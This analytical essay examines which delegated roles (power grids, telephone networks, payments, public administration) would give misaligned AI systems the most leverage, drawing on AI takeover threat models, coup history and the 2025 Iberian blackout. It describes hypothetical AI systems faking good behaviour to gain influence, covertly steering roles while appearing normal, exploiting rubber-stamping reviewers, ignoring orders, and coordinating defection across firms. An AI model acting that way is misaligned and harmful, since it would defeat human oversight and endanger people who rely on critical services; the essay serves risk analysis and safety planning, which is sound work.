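# Which delegated roles would give misaligned AI systems the most leverage

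## Why the job an AI system holds matters if it turns against people

Companies and governments are giving AI systems delegated roles in power grids, telecommunications, cloud services, cybersecurity, payments, logistics and public administration. A system in a delegated role has standing permission to decide or act on an organisation's behalf. Many of the newer systems are agents, programs that use a large language model (an AI model trained on vast amounts of text) to operate other software. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which a person sets the goal and the agent picks the means, calls on tools or other agents, and acts directly on outside systems, for instance by making a payment.

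Most worries about AI systems concern ordinary mistakes. A smaller literature covers misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend and would reject. A correlated defection would occur if many deployed systems turned against human interests at about the same time. The harm would depend partly on the systems' capabilities and partly on their leverage, meaning how much a system's role lets it change what people can do or stop them from responding.

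### The argument for correlated defection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train AI systems by trying out enormous numbers of ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. If one candidate system understands its situation and seeks influence for itself, it will score well too, because systems that perform well are trusted with more. Stricter selection may not help, because if people hand more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence.

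Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems. He worries because a great many goals would lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured because training makes small changes to behaviour that already succeeds, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to fake good behaviour.

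Christiano argues that influence-seeking systems would mostly do useful work once deployed. Now and then one would fail badly (an automated company might take the money and run), and people would deal with it. If they handle small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized warning. Meanwhile society would rely on the systems more and more, until it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Past that point, the systems would stand to gain more from controlling what is left after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse, which puts other systems in conditions they weren't trained for. He also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order, the automated institution ignores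 it, and their attempts to respond run into the same problem.

Some systems in that cascade break down because conditions are unfamiliar, which isn't defection, while others defect because they expect to gain. Christiano thinks the two would be hard to separate in practice, which may be right, but evidence that systems break down together is much easier to find than evidence that they share aims.

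In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog *Cold Takes*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) bases his argument on how many copies of an AI system could run at once. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever first trains one with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Karnofsky assumes this will happen around 2036. That many copies would be more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money and rent more hardware. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the systems coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons why they might for later essays.

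The number of AI copies does not settle the outcome by itself. The main reason, which Karnofsky gives, is that the copies run on servers, and most of the servers stand in a few places that people could attack or switch off if everyone could see that the copies were hostile. The copies would therefore need somewhere safe to operate, and he lists ways of getting it: human allies who rent property, threats against political leaders or chief executives, deception inside a company's own server farm, or military equipment that AI systems already operate. Each of these is a way of acquiring a position or using one already held. A few thousand copies with privileged access, meaning permission to change systems, accounts or security settings that ordinary users cannot change, start in a much stronger position than several hundred million copies that can only return text to whoever asked for it.

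The job an AI system holds matters less as systems grow more capable. A vastly superhuman system might persuade people to give it access or break through their restrictions, whatever job it started with. Delegated roles matter most in a middle range, where systems are skilled enough to exploit a position but would struggle to gain one they hadn't been given. Philosopher Adam Bales describes a similar range for a related question in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He says weak systems could not gain power over people, while extremely strong ones would have little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance. He leaves open whether there is any range between the two.

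Bales also distinguishes three losses that are often grouped together as "takeover". Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build decent lives, including access to food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. AI systems could become more capable without causing any of these losses, because one party's new abilities need not come at another's expense. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gets rich and also leaves patients better off. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems to gain that much power is still speculative. A role in the electricity supply is most directly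 relevant to incapacitation, while a role in public administration is more relevant to domination and disenfranchisement.

### Two copies of one model in different jobs

Suppose two copies of the same model turn against people. One drafts advertisements for a retailer. The other reviews changes to the equipment that carries calls on a national telephone network, and engineers cannot make a change without its approval. The first can write false or offensive copy, which a marketing manager reads and throws away. The second can approve a harmful change or hold up an urgent repair. If the network fails as a result, people cannot call an ambulance, and the engineers who would fix it may be relying on the same network to reach one another.

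The models are identical, so the difference must lie around them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built their *Loss of Control Playbook* on this kind of outside factor. They chose it for a practical reason. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, what smaller skills make up those capabilities, or at what level they become dangerous. Policymakers can inspect a deployment without waiting for an answer, and the playbook directs them to three things:

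- The deployment context is the environment together with the use. A system that transliterates old documents for an army and one that helps choose the army's targets work in the same environment and carry very different risks.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available, such as the means to send email or open accounts with a cloud provider.
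- Permissions are what people have authorised the system to do with those opportunities. A system may be able to reach a social media site and have permission to read posts there, but not to publish them.

Stix and colleagues count a context as high-stakes if a malfunction would probably have severe effects and if complexity or short response times make it likely to spread. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research itself. Of the telephone system and the advertising system, only the first qualifies. But a job title is a poor guide to leverage, because a system's permissions can change while its title stays the same. For example, the advertising system would gain leverage if the retailer later let it buy advertising space and publish without review.

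We can compare roles by their reach, speed of effect, and replaceability. Reach is how many people and other essential functions a role affects. Speed of effect is how soon an action in the role leads to serious consequences, compared with how long people need to notice and respond. Replaceability is how quickly and cheaply people can restore the function without the AI system that performed it. The entries below for the two imaginary systems are illustrative.

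| Measure | What to count | Advertisement drafter | Telephone change approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | People affected; other essential functions that stop or degrade | One retailer's customers; no other function | Most callers in the country; emergency calls and any service that runs over the network |
| Speed of effect | Minutes, hours or days to serious harm, against the time to notice and respond | Days, if serious harm comes at all; a reviewer needs minutes | Minutes; engineers may need hours |
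| Replaceability | Time and cost to restore the function without the system | An afternoon and a copywriter | Hours if trained staff can take over; much longer if they have left |

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). These qualities overlap with reach and replaceability. Of 40 scenarios they found in the literature, only 12 were concrete enough to graph, and even for those they used economic damage as a stand-in for both qualities. Their measurements are therefore rough, and estimates for individual roles will be too.

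Replaceability is the easiest of the measures to overrate. It depends on a fallback, a manual or other way to do the job when the usual system is unavailable, and a fallback can decay while the automated system is working well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites a study of clinicians who used AI to help detect tumours. After three months, their ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by 6 per cent. This is one study of one medical skill, and a network engineer's skills may hold up better or worse. Still, an operator whose emergency plan relies on staff taking over by hand needs to know when they last did so.

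### Denial and steering

An AI system can abuse a role in two ways. It can stop or degrade the function it performs, so that calls fail or payments do not arrive (denial). It can also use the role's authority for other ends while the function appears to work normally (steering). For example, an AI system that runs a telephone network could keep calls going through while approving changes that suit its own purposes along with the changes engineers need.

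People notice denial quickly. Failed calls alert the operator, who starts looking for the cause within minutes, and the system probably loses its post. Its leverage therefore depends on doing serious damage before people respond, or on leaving them without the means to restore the service. Steering can continue until someone notices it. Karnofsky describes a large-scale case in which a company's AI systems appear to be working on profitable projects but are using its servers as a base and sending money elsewhere to acquire more. Months could pass between the first abuse and its discovery, and the system may use that time to obtain further access. A system could also steer for years and turn to denial only at the end, which is close to what happens to Christiano's military leaders.

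People may well be bad at spotting steering. Reed and colleagues note that when someone asks a language model why it made a decision, the model produces a plausible explanation that need not be true. They also warn that people whose job is to approve an AI system's suggestions may drift into rubber-stamping them. Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Those were ordinary errors on an annotation task, and nobody had designed them to escape notice. A reviewer would presumably do worse against a system that chose when to mislead them, though a telephone company can also check the equipment itself instead of relying on the system's account.

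### Handing over roles and taking them back

This matters only if people put AI systems in powerful roles and then fail to remove them in time. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that people will do both. It claims that AI systems will not need to seize anything, because "humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of ever more powerful AI, and the essay is part of a series that gives individual authors' views.

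The first half of the argument is about commercial competition. In 2016 Google used AI from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy needed for cooling its servers by 40 per cent, and a gain like that soon becomes the standard everyone has to meet. The essay then describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading systems. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its system blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns far more. Competition therefore favours firms that don't insist on understanding their systems' recommendations. Because organisations want the strongest system they can afford, a system strong enough to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy.

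Roles given to AI systems can also be hard to take back. People can switch off servers, but switching them all off at once requires governments and factions to agree that the danger is real. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the risk to life, and the country instead dimmed its lights voluntarily for one minute. Removing an AI system gets harder as people come to depend on it. If a hospital saves 200 lives a week with AI and saved 100 without it, removing the system means 100 more deaths a week, even if people thought the old death rate acceptable the year before.

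There are good replies to the first half. The trading example comes from a business where speed is profitable and a mistake mostly costs the firm its own money. Discussing employment, Bengio and colleagues say that institutional and organisational friction, the work of integrating new systems with old ones, and cost may slow adoption even when capabilities advance quickly. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators tend to require testing and certification before anyone may use AI to control physical processes. A grid operator also doesn't win customers by skipping review, though a trading firm might. Bales guesses that people will act to reduce the risks, but he regards the question as open.

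However, Stix and colleagues expect the pressure to grant AI systems broad permissions to grow as the systems improve, because the benefits of doing so grow too. They foresee a "state of vulnerability", in which capable systems hold enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something triggers it, and they call it implausible that society will avoid reaching one. Friction may also fall. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano pointed out that deploying an AI system today often requires understanding the work quite well first, and that this step is itself likely to be automated. Overall, friction looks like a reason to expect delays, with the longest in the most heavily regulated jobs, but only a weak reason to expect humans to keep those jobs.

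The essay is less convincing on taking roles back, because its examples concern switching everything off. A telephone company that distrusts its approval system can suspend it without an international agreement. The essay also notes that AI is making it cheaper to switch software, which helps an operator that wants to change suppliers. The coordination problem returns when many operators have to act within the same few hours, when the people who could do the work by hand have gone, or when the replacement system has the same fault as the original. The difficulty of taking a role back therefore varies by role, and whether a replacement shares the original's fault depends on how similar different firms' systems are.

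### Whether systems in different firms would act together

Many organisations buy their AI from the same few providers. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which major cloud providers offer ready-made general capabilities and other companies build them into their own products. Two unconnected firms may therefore run the same model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still reduce overall welfare, because their failures become correlated. Among AI agents, monoculture can leave a system without a working backup. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that if the main system and its backup run on the same model, both can fail at the same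 moment on the same input.

Buying AI models from a second company helps less than one would expect, because different models often learn from the same public text, share a basic design and go through similar training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that language models from different providers pick identical wrong answers more often than they would by chance, so counting providers may overstate the variety in a system. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent, and a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

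Correlated errors seem to become a worse problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make similar mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company.

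This evidence concerns shared errors, which don't show that systems share an aim. The finding closest to coordination comes from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which describes experiments with games where players' results depend on whether their choices match. Even with no reward for agreeing or disagreeing, language models' choices were substantially more alike than people's. Systems that tend to make the same choice could therefore act at the same moment without exchanging messages. Christiano's scenario doesn't require a conspiracy either, because one public shock could change the incentives of many systems at once. But picking the same option in a game falls far short of showing that systems would share a hostile purpose, hide it and act on it together.

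There are also reasons to expect AI systems to diverge. Copies of one model in different firms work under different instructions, with different tools and data, and Reed and colleagues cite research on how an agent's behaviour shifts over its interactions. Bales asks whether AI systems would choose one another as partners at all. That would depend on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, what people could offer them instead, and whether they have better ways of making agreements with each other than with humans. If several strong systems compete, people might ally with some against others, and a system that could get what it wanted through trade might find force too risky. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments gives no protection if AI systems share goals that humans do not and are willing to coordinate. That is true, but whether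 they would meet those conditions is the point in dispute. The agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 all belonged to one developer, OpenAI, so that incident does not show that different developers' systems would coordinate.

The worry that AI systems at different firms could break down together is therefore well supported, while the idea that they could defect together remains a conjecture. Joint defection is most plausible among copies of a single model, since training presumably gave them all the same aims. So it is important to know how many firms use the same model for a given role, as well as how much power that role has within any one firm.

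Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control broadly, to include both AI systems actively undermining human control and people passively giving it up, a slower process often called gradual disempowerment. It quotes the first International AI Safety Report (2025), in which some experts considered such an outcome within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so great. Bengio and colleagues found experts still divided in the 2026 edition. Stix and colleagues add that solving the alignment problem would not entirely remove the danger, because a malfunction in a system with broad permissions could cause the same kind of harm.

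## What coup plotters try to seize, and why

Nobody has recorded an attempt by AI systems to take over a country, but small groups of people have often tried. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. A coup attempt here means an open, unconstitutional attempt by officers to replace whoever holds executive power. The plotters had few people and little time, so they had to choose which positions to take first.

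Writers on coups disagree about which positions matter. In 1931 the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte emphasized technical services such as power, railways and telephones. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, argued in 1968 that plotters win by using the state's own machinery while everyone else fails to react. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in 2014 that they win by convincing officers that they have already won. If Malaparte is right, misaligned AI systems would gain the most leverage from running infrastructure. If Luttwak is right, they would gain it from issuing or carrying out official orders, and if Singh is right, from controlling what people hear in a crisis.

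### Malaparte and the technical services

Malaparte's *Coup d'État: The Technique of Revolution* describes how the Bolsheviks took Petrograd, then the Russian capital, in October 1917. In his telling, Leon Trotsky picked about a thousand workers, soldiers and sailors, who rehearsed for ten days in the middle of the city. Unarmed and in daylight, they walked in groups of three or four around the telephone and telegraph exchanges, the stations and the head offices of the technical services, and nobody noticed them. Malaparte concluded that the technique did not depend on ideology or circumstances and would work almost anywhere.

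Other accounts of 1917 suggest that the Bolsheviks succeeded in large part because many soldiers and workers already supported them. Victor Serge, a revolutionary who joined the Bolsheviks, reports that 14,000 of the 17,000 soldiers who voted in one election before the rising chose the party. The Bolsheviks also won majorities that autumn in the soviets (elected councils of workers and soldiers) of Petrograd and Moscow. According to *The Day of the Petrograd Soviet* (2017), a blog's chronicle of the revolution, delegates from the city's garrison resolved a week before the rising to ignore any order that the Soviet's soldiers' section had not countersigned. If so, the government had lost control of most of its troops before the plotters seized a telephone exchange, and a thousand men could take the city because a much larger garrison would not stop them.

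Serge and Trotsky wrote from the winning side and had reason to describe a popular movement instead of a clever raid. But Trotsky does not dismiss technique. He writes that Bolshevik organisers in Moscow agreed unanimously on seizing power but could not settle how to do it. A few days after the rising, officer cadets fighting for the fallen government seized the telegraph agency and held the telephone exchange. The Bolsheviks' forces recaptured the agency and besieged the exchange. The cadets held the kind of building that Malaparte thought decisive, but no garrison supported them.

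### Luttwak and the failure to react

Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (revised edition 2016, first published 1968) defines a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to displace the government from control of the rest. This can work because a modern bureaucracy behaves to some extent like a machine. Each department has its own area of work and a chain of command, and officials carry out orders that come from the right source at the right level. Plotters would gain little by wrecking this machine, because they need one part of it to help them seize the others during the coup, and they need it to govern afterwards.

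Coup plotters mainly hope that the people who could stop them will do nothing. Luttwak describes junior officials who obey whoever sits at district headquarters as long as that person can pay their salaries. Most senior officials and officers wait, because they judge it safer than resisting alone. He calls this lack of reaction the key to a coup's victory. He thinks a coup in Britain would collapse soon after any initial success because the public and the civil service would react. Many British people follow politics and care about legitimate government even when they dislike the government of the day. He adds that officials in the most advanced states judge whether an order is proper before they carry it out.

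South Korea illustrates how much a single position can matter. In 1977, at the urging of the United States, the country merged the security organisations of its army, navy and air force to improve its defence against North Korean commandos. After the president was assassinated two years later, Chun Doo Hwan, the two-star general in charge of the merged command, used it to condemn the army's chief of staff, pass over every officer above him and make himself president. Luttwak believes this could not have happened with three competing organisations.

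Rulers who fear coups therefore keep several armed forces and discourage them from talking to one another. They also spy on their own officers, but the spies who watch plotters are in the best position to join them. Rulers usually respond by having several spy agencies, so that any spy tempted to join a plot must worry that another plotter is also a spy. Syria had five such agencies before its civil war. These arrangements are expensive, and Luttwak blames them for some Arab armies' poor coordination in war.

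### Singh and the choice each officer faces

Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), draws on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with people who took part in coups. He rejects the views that coups are battles, which the stronger side wins, or violent elections, which the more popular side wins. According to a review of the book by Orbach, a historian of coups (*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, 2017), most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They joined the side that looked likely to win because they wanted to keep themselves and their soldiers safe.

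Each officer's best choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do, which makes a coup a coordination game. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz in The Strategy Bridge, describes Singh's model as a version of a standard game called the battle of the sexes. Suppose that two commanders have troops in the capital. The loyalist prefers the government and the sympathiser prefers the plotters, but both would rather end up on the side they dislike than fight each other. The table shows their payoffs, with the loyalist's first, using illustrative numbers.

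| | Sympathiser backs the coup | Sympathiser backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalist backs the coup | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Loyalist backs the government | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both back the coup, or both back the government, neither gains by switching alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let *p* be the loyalist's estimate of the probability that the sympathiser will back the coup. Joining the coup is worth *p* to him, and staying with the government is worth 2(1 − *p*). He therefore joins the coup when *p* is above two-thirds, even though he would prefer it to fail. By the same arithmetic, the sympathiser stays with the government if she thinks the loyalist's chance of joining the coup is below one-third.

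This explains why plotters want a radio station. If they send each commander a private letter announcing that the coup has succeeded, the loyalist may not believe his, and he doesn't know whether the sympathiser received one. If they announce it on national radio instead, each commander knows that the other heard it and knows that the other knows this too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws on the political scientist Michael Chwe's work on it. The loyalist may be sure that the announcement is a lie and still join, if he is more than two-thirds sure that the sympathiser will act on it. A third commander who slept through the broadcast faces the same pressure once he learns that the others heard it.

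Plotters should therefore use the airtime to claim that they have already won, not to explain their grievances. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of his book *Seizing Power*. Singh's most striking case is the failed Soviet coup of 1991. The plotters had the military's leaders on their side and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance. But Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were elderly men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that anyone would obey them and called off their attack on parliament at the last moment.

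### Success by rank

Of the 471 coup attempts Singh studied, 238 succeeded. Challengers from the top of the armed forces, usually generals, made 274 of the attempts. The rest came from the middle ranks (majors to colonels) and the bottom (captains and below). Singh finds that the chance of success rises with the plotters' rank.

The difference is large in Albrecht and colleagues' newer data, which sort plotters by political position instead of rank. Elite officers, who already belonged to the political leadership, succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts, or about 146 of 191. Officers outside the leadership succeeded in 29 per cent, or about 83 of 286. An officer's rank often doesn't match his political position. Gamal Abdel Nasser was only a colonel when he pushed aside General Naguib in Egypt in 1954, but Albrecht and colleagues count him as an insider because he sat on the ruling military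 council.

Singh attributes the pattern to credibility. When a chief of staff announces that the army has changed sides, other officers believe him, but a captain who makes the same claim sounds desperate. Sutton points out that senior officers may command more force. Selection could also explain part of the gap. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues from a theoretical model that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so success rates measure the risks they accept. A captain with little to lose might attempt a coup at odds a general would refuse. Capozza also says that success is highest for the actors with the least firepower, which counts against Sutton's explanation. The data are therefore good evidence that insiders do better, but much weaker evidence for Singh's explanation.

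Singh's case studies have limits too. Seven of the eight come from Ghana, and Orbach objects that a sample starting in 1950 leaves out important coups in Europe, China and Japan. The Strategy Bridge doubts Singh's reading of a Ghanaian attempt in 1967, in which the plotters gained control of messaging but loyal mid-level officers still arrested them.

### Turkey, 15 July 2016

The coup attempt in Turkey tested Singh's advice two years after he published it. The plotters took the state broadcaster TRT, the news channel CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*. They also closed highways and attacked government buildings, as On the Media's *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* (2016) recounts. They used a captured television station to address the nation and tried to present the coup as finished.

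But they had failed to kill President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and they did not control the mobile networks, the internet or all the other broadcasters. Erdoğan addressed the country through an iPhone. Crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, all the major opposition parties denounced the coup, and it failed.

In terms of the game, an officer who had heard only the plotters' broadcast could expect his colleagues to join the coup. Once the president appeared, alive and free, the officer knew that his colleagues had probably seen the president too. The plotters could no longer make victory common knowledge, because everyone could see that the government was still fighting. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast can no longer settle a coup in a country with many channels. Luttwak likewise says that plotters now gain little by seizing "the radio station", because even small countries may have a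 dozen broadcasters and social media have taken much of their audience.

Orbach also thinks the crowds contradict Singh's claim that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup. They do count against that claim, but they fit Singh's mechanism, because a crowd around a tank is one more public sign of who is winning. We can't tell from Turkey how much the crowds mattered compared with the president's survival or the loyalty of particular units. In Germany in July 1944, as in Turkey, the government needed only one working channel to show that its leader had survived. Officers who had tried to kill Hitler failed to take the radio stations, and after Joseph Goebbels announced on air that Hitler was alive, even some of their supporters deserted them.

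### What carries over to AI systems

The value of a few critical positions carries over well to AI systems. Chun's merged command gave him more power than a two-star general would normally have, and a delegated role can likewise give an AI system more leverage than you would expect from the role's title. A company can also imitate Syria's rival spy agencies by running its main AI system on one model and the system that monitors it on another, so that the monitor has no obvious reason to help the main system. However, models from different providers share some errors, which weakens this protection.

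Delay is also a danger with AI systems, and may be worse than in a coup. An operator who waits during a correlated defection leaves the AI systems running, just as an official who waits during a coup helps the plotters. Soldiers in the streets make it obvious that something is happening, but AI systems that misbehave in forty firms may look like forty separate faults, and each firm may spend the first hours looking for a bug.

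Singh's game also describes the choice that human operators would face. Suppose ten banks use the same model and each sees a few strange transactions. A bank that suspends the system alone loses business to the other nine, and its managers look foolish if nothing is wrong. If all ten suspend it together, none loses customers to a rival, so each waits for a sign that the others will act. A regulator's public warning could be that sign, much as Erdoğan's appearance was, but only if it travels over a channel that the suspect systems do not control. AI systems that could delay or contradict the warning would have leverage over every bank at once, and any skill at persuasion would increase that leverage.

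Other features of coups do not apply to AI systems. Officers need a broadcast to coordinate, but copies of one model might not, because they tend to make similar choices. Plotters need other people to obey their orders, whereas an AI system with permission to approve payments or change network settings can do so without persuading a soldier or a clerk. It may also already hold the post that plotters would have to capture, so there may be no seizure for anyone to notice. It still depends on people for physical work such as repairs, unless machines do that too.

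Coups are also decided within hours or days. Plotters quickly lose supporters if they don't look like they are winning, so silence or hesitation can ruin them. An AI system that is steering has no such deadline and may gain by waiting. Coups usually involve little bloodshed, partly because both sides want to rule the country afterwards and do not want to destroy it. A misaligned AI system might want the infrastructure intact for its own use, but it would not necessarily share the officers' reluctance to harm people.

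### People who use AI to seize power

Recent work on AI-enabled coups concerns people who use AI systems to seize power, so the systems may be doing exactly what someone wants. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI removes the need for many human helpers, which plotters have always had to recruit and any of whom could refuse. With a large enough AI workforce, a small group might take over a government without anyone else's help, even in a mature democracy, where coups almost never happen today.

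Hadshar describes three ways someone could gain control of enough military AI systems for a coup. Developers might train the systems to obey a particular official instead of the law. Someone might give the systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to behave as intended while serving a person or small group. These systems might then pass their loyalties on to later generations of AI systems. A country or company with a large advantage in hacking might also disable or take over many systems at once.

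Luttwak thinks advanced states resist coups because their officials judge which orders are proper. If a government replaces those officials with AI systems that execute any order from the right source, it restores the unquestioning obedience that makes a coup possible. AI systems that refuse improper orders would preserve the safeguard only if they were aligned, because a misaligned system's judgement about which orders are improper can't be trusted.

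A secretly loyal system and a misaligned one would be equally hard to recognise from outside, since both would do their jobs normally until it suited them to stop. But a secretly loyal system serves human sponsors, who can give it posts and protect it from inspection, while a misaligned system would have to acquire such help or manage without it. Hadshar's routes are hypothetical, and she concedes that they may sound far-fetched. She hopes that armed forces will be cautious, though competition between great powers could rush them. She also notes that no single institution makes all the important decisions, so even a group that captured a government might be far from controlling everything else.

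### Disruption is not rule

One objection to comparing infrastructure failures with coups is that cutting off a city's electricity does not make anybody obey. The Hungarian revolutionaries of 1956 lost even though they held far more than a power station. They quickly controlled the army, the police, the radio and the country's communications, but the old government's main source of power was the Soviet army, which answered to Moscow. Luttwak makes the related point that power in democracies is spread so widely that there is no single thing to seize.

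The objection most weakens the case for roles whose leverage comes from the ability to cut off a service, such as running power grids, telephone networks or freight schedules. Halting every train does not let an AI system collect taxes or command the police. Cloud services and payments are intermediate cases, because a system that runs them may be able to steer them as well as stop them, for example by choosing whose payments go through. The objection has least force against public administration and the management of accounts and permissions, because other people and machines routinely carry out the decisions made in those roles, and official authority brings obedience.

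However, misaligned AI systems could do terrible harm without ruling anyone. People who lose heat, water and food for weeks suffer what Bales calls incapacitation. Cutting off services can also protect other abuses by keeping people from responding to them. Erdoğan needed a working phone network to reach the country during the coup attempt, so AI systems that shut it down could have silenced him that night. An outage of one night might decide a coup, but incapacitating a population would require keeping engineers from restoring supplies for weeks.

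## Power grids and industrial control

Telephones, card payments, water pumps and servers all need electricity, so an AI system that helps run the power grid can affect more people at once than it could in almost any other role. Its leverage depends on which part of the grid it controls and how quickly engineers can restore supply without it.

### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little electricity, so power plants must produce what customers use from second to second. European generators spin in step to produce alternating current at 50 hertz (cycles per second). If customers use more than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and if customers use less, the frequency rises. The generators' inertia slows both changes.

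After a sudden loss of generation, the frequency starts to fall by roughly this many hertz per second:

*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the lost power, *S* is the combined capacity of the generators still running, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could replace their full output. Suppose an isolated grid loses 3 gigawatts (GW) of power and has 30 GW of generators still running, with *H* at 2 seconds. Its frequency falls by 50 × 3 / (2 × 2 × 30), or 1.25 hertz each second. Grids in continental Europe start disconnecting customers automatically at 49 hertz, and this one would reach that frequency in 0.8 seconds if nothing else responded.

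Other power plants do respond. European rules require the first automatic reserves to start within 2 seconds and deliver in full within 30 seconds, according to the German university FAU (2025). Slower automatic controls then return the frequency to normal over several minutes.

Voltage needs separate control because it varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines supply reactive power, so they tend to raise the voltage.

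Devices called relays disconnect a line, transformer or generator within a fraction of a second if its voltage, current or frequency leaves the safe range. This protects the equipment, but the rest of the grid must then run without it. Control room operators work more slowly. They forecast demand, check that the grid could survive the loss of any one large component, connect and disconnect lines, and tell power plants to change their output.

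| Layer | Time available | What does the work now | What an AI system could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds to seconds | Relays with fixed settings | Choose or approve the settings |
| Automatic balancing | Seconds to minutes | Controllers in plants and batteries | Control plants, batteries or large groups of small devices |
| Control room | Minutes to hours | Operators with monitoring software | Sort alarms, recommend switching, or carry it out |
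| Planning | Hours to years | Engineers and market software | Forecast demand, choose reserves, schedule maintenance |

A language model is too slow to replace a relay, but it could still influence how one behaves by choosing its settings. Settings chosen in March affect how the relay responds to an emergency in July, when nobody has time to check them.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

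Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, published a 49-member expert panel's findings in March 2026. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), a slide summary of the findings, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

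The panel found that several causes combined. Around noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by switching in extra lines and reducing the flow between the two countries, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Spain, unlike Portugal, which had a limit of 420 kilovolts, allowed up to 435 on its 400-kilovolt grid, which left little room before generators would disconnect to protect themselves. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they did not adjust when the voltage changed. Some conventional plants also gave less voltage support than the rules required.

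ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, gives the sequence to the second:

- 12:32:57: a transformer at a generating site in Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 megawatts (MW).
- 12:33:16 to 12:33:18: solar and wind plants disconnect across south-western and central Spain, bringing the loss to about 2.5 GW.
- 12:33:19: the frequency falls, and the peninsula drops out of step with the rest of Europe.
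- 12:33:21: the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect.
- 12:33:24: the direct-current link stops exporting power to France.

Many of the generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and made further losses more likely. The automatic system that disconnects customers operated, but it was designed for a shortage of power and could not correct excess voltage. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which the trade publication Digital Substation reports as 100 per cent of each country's load.

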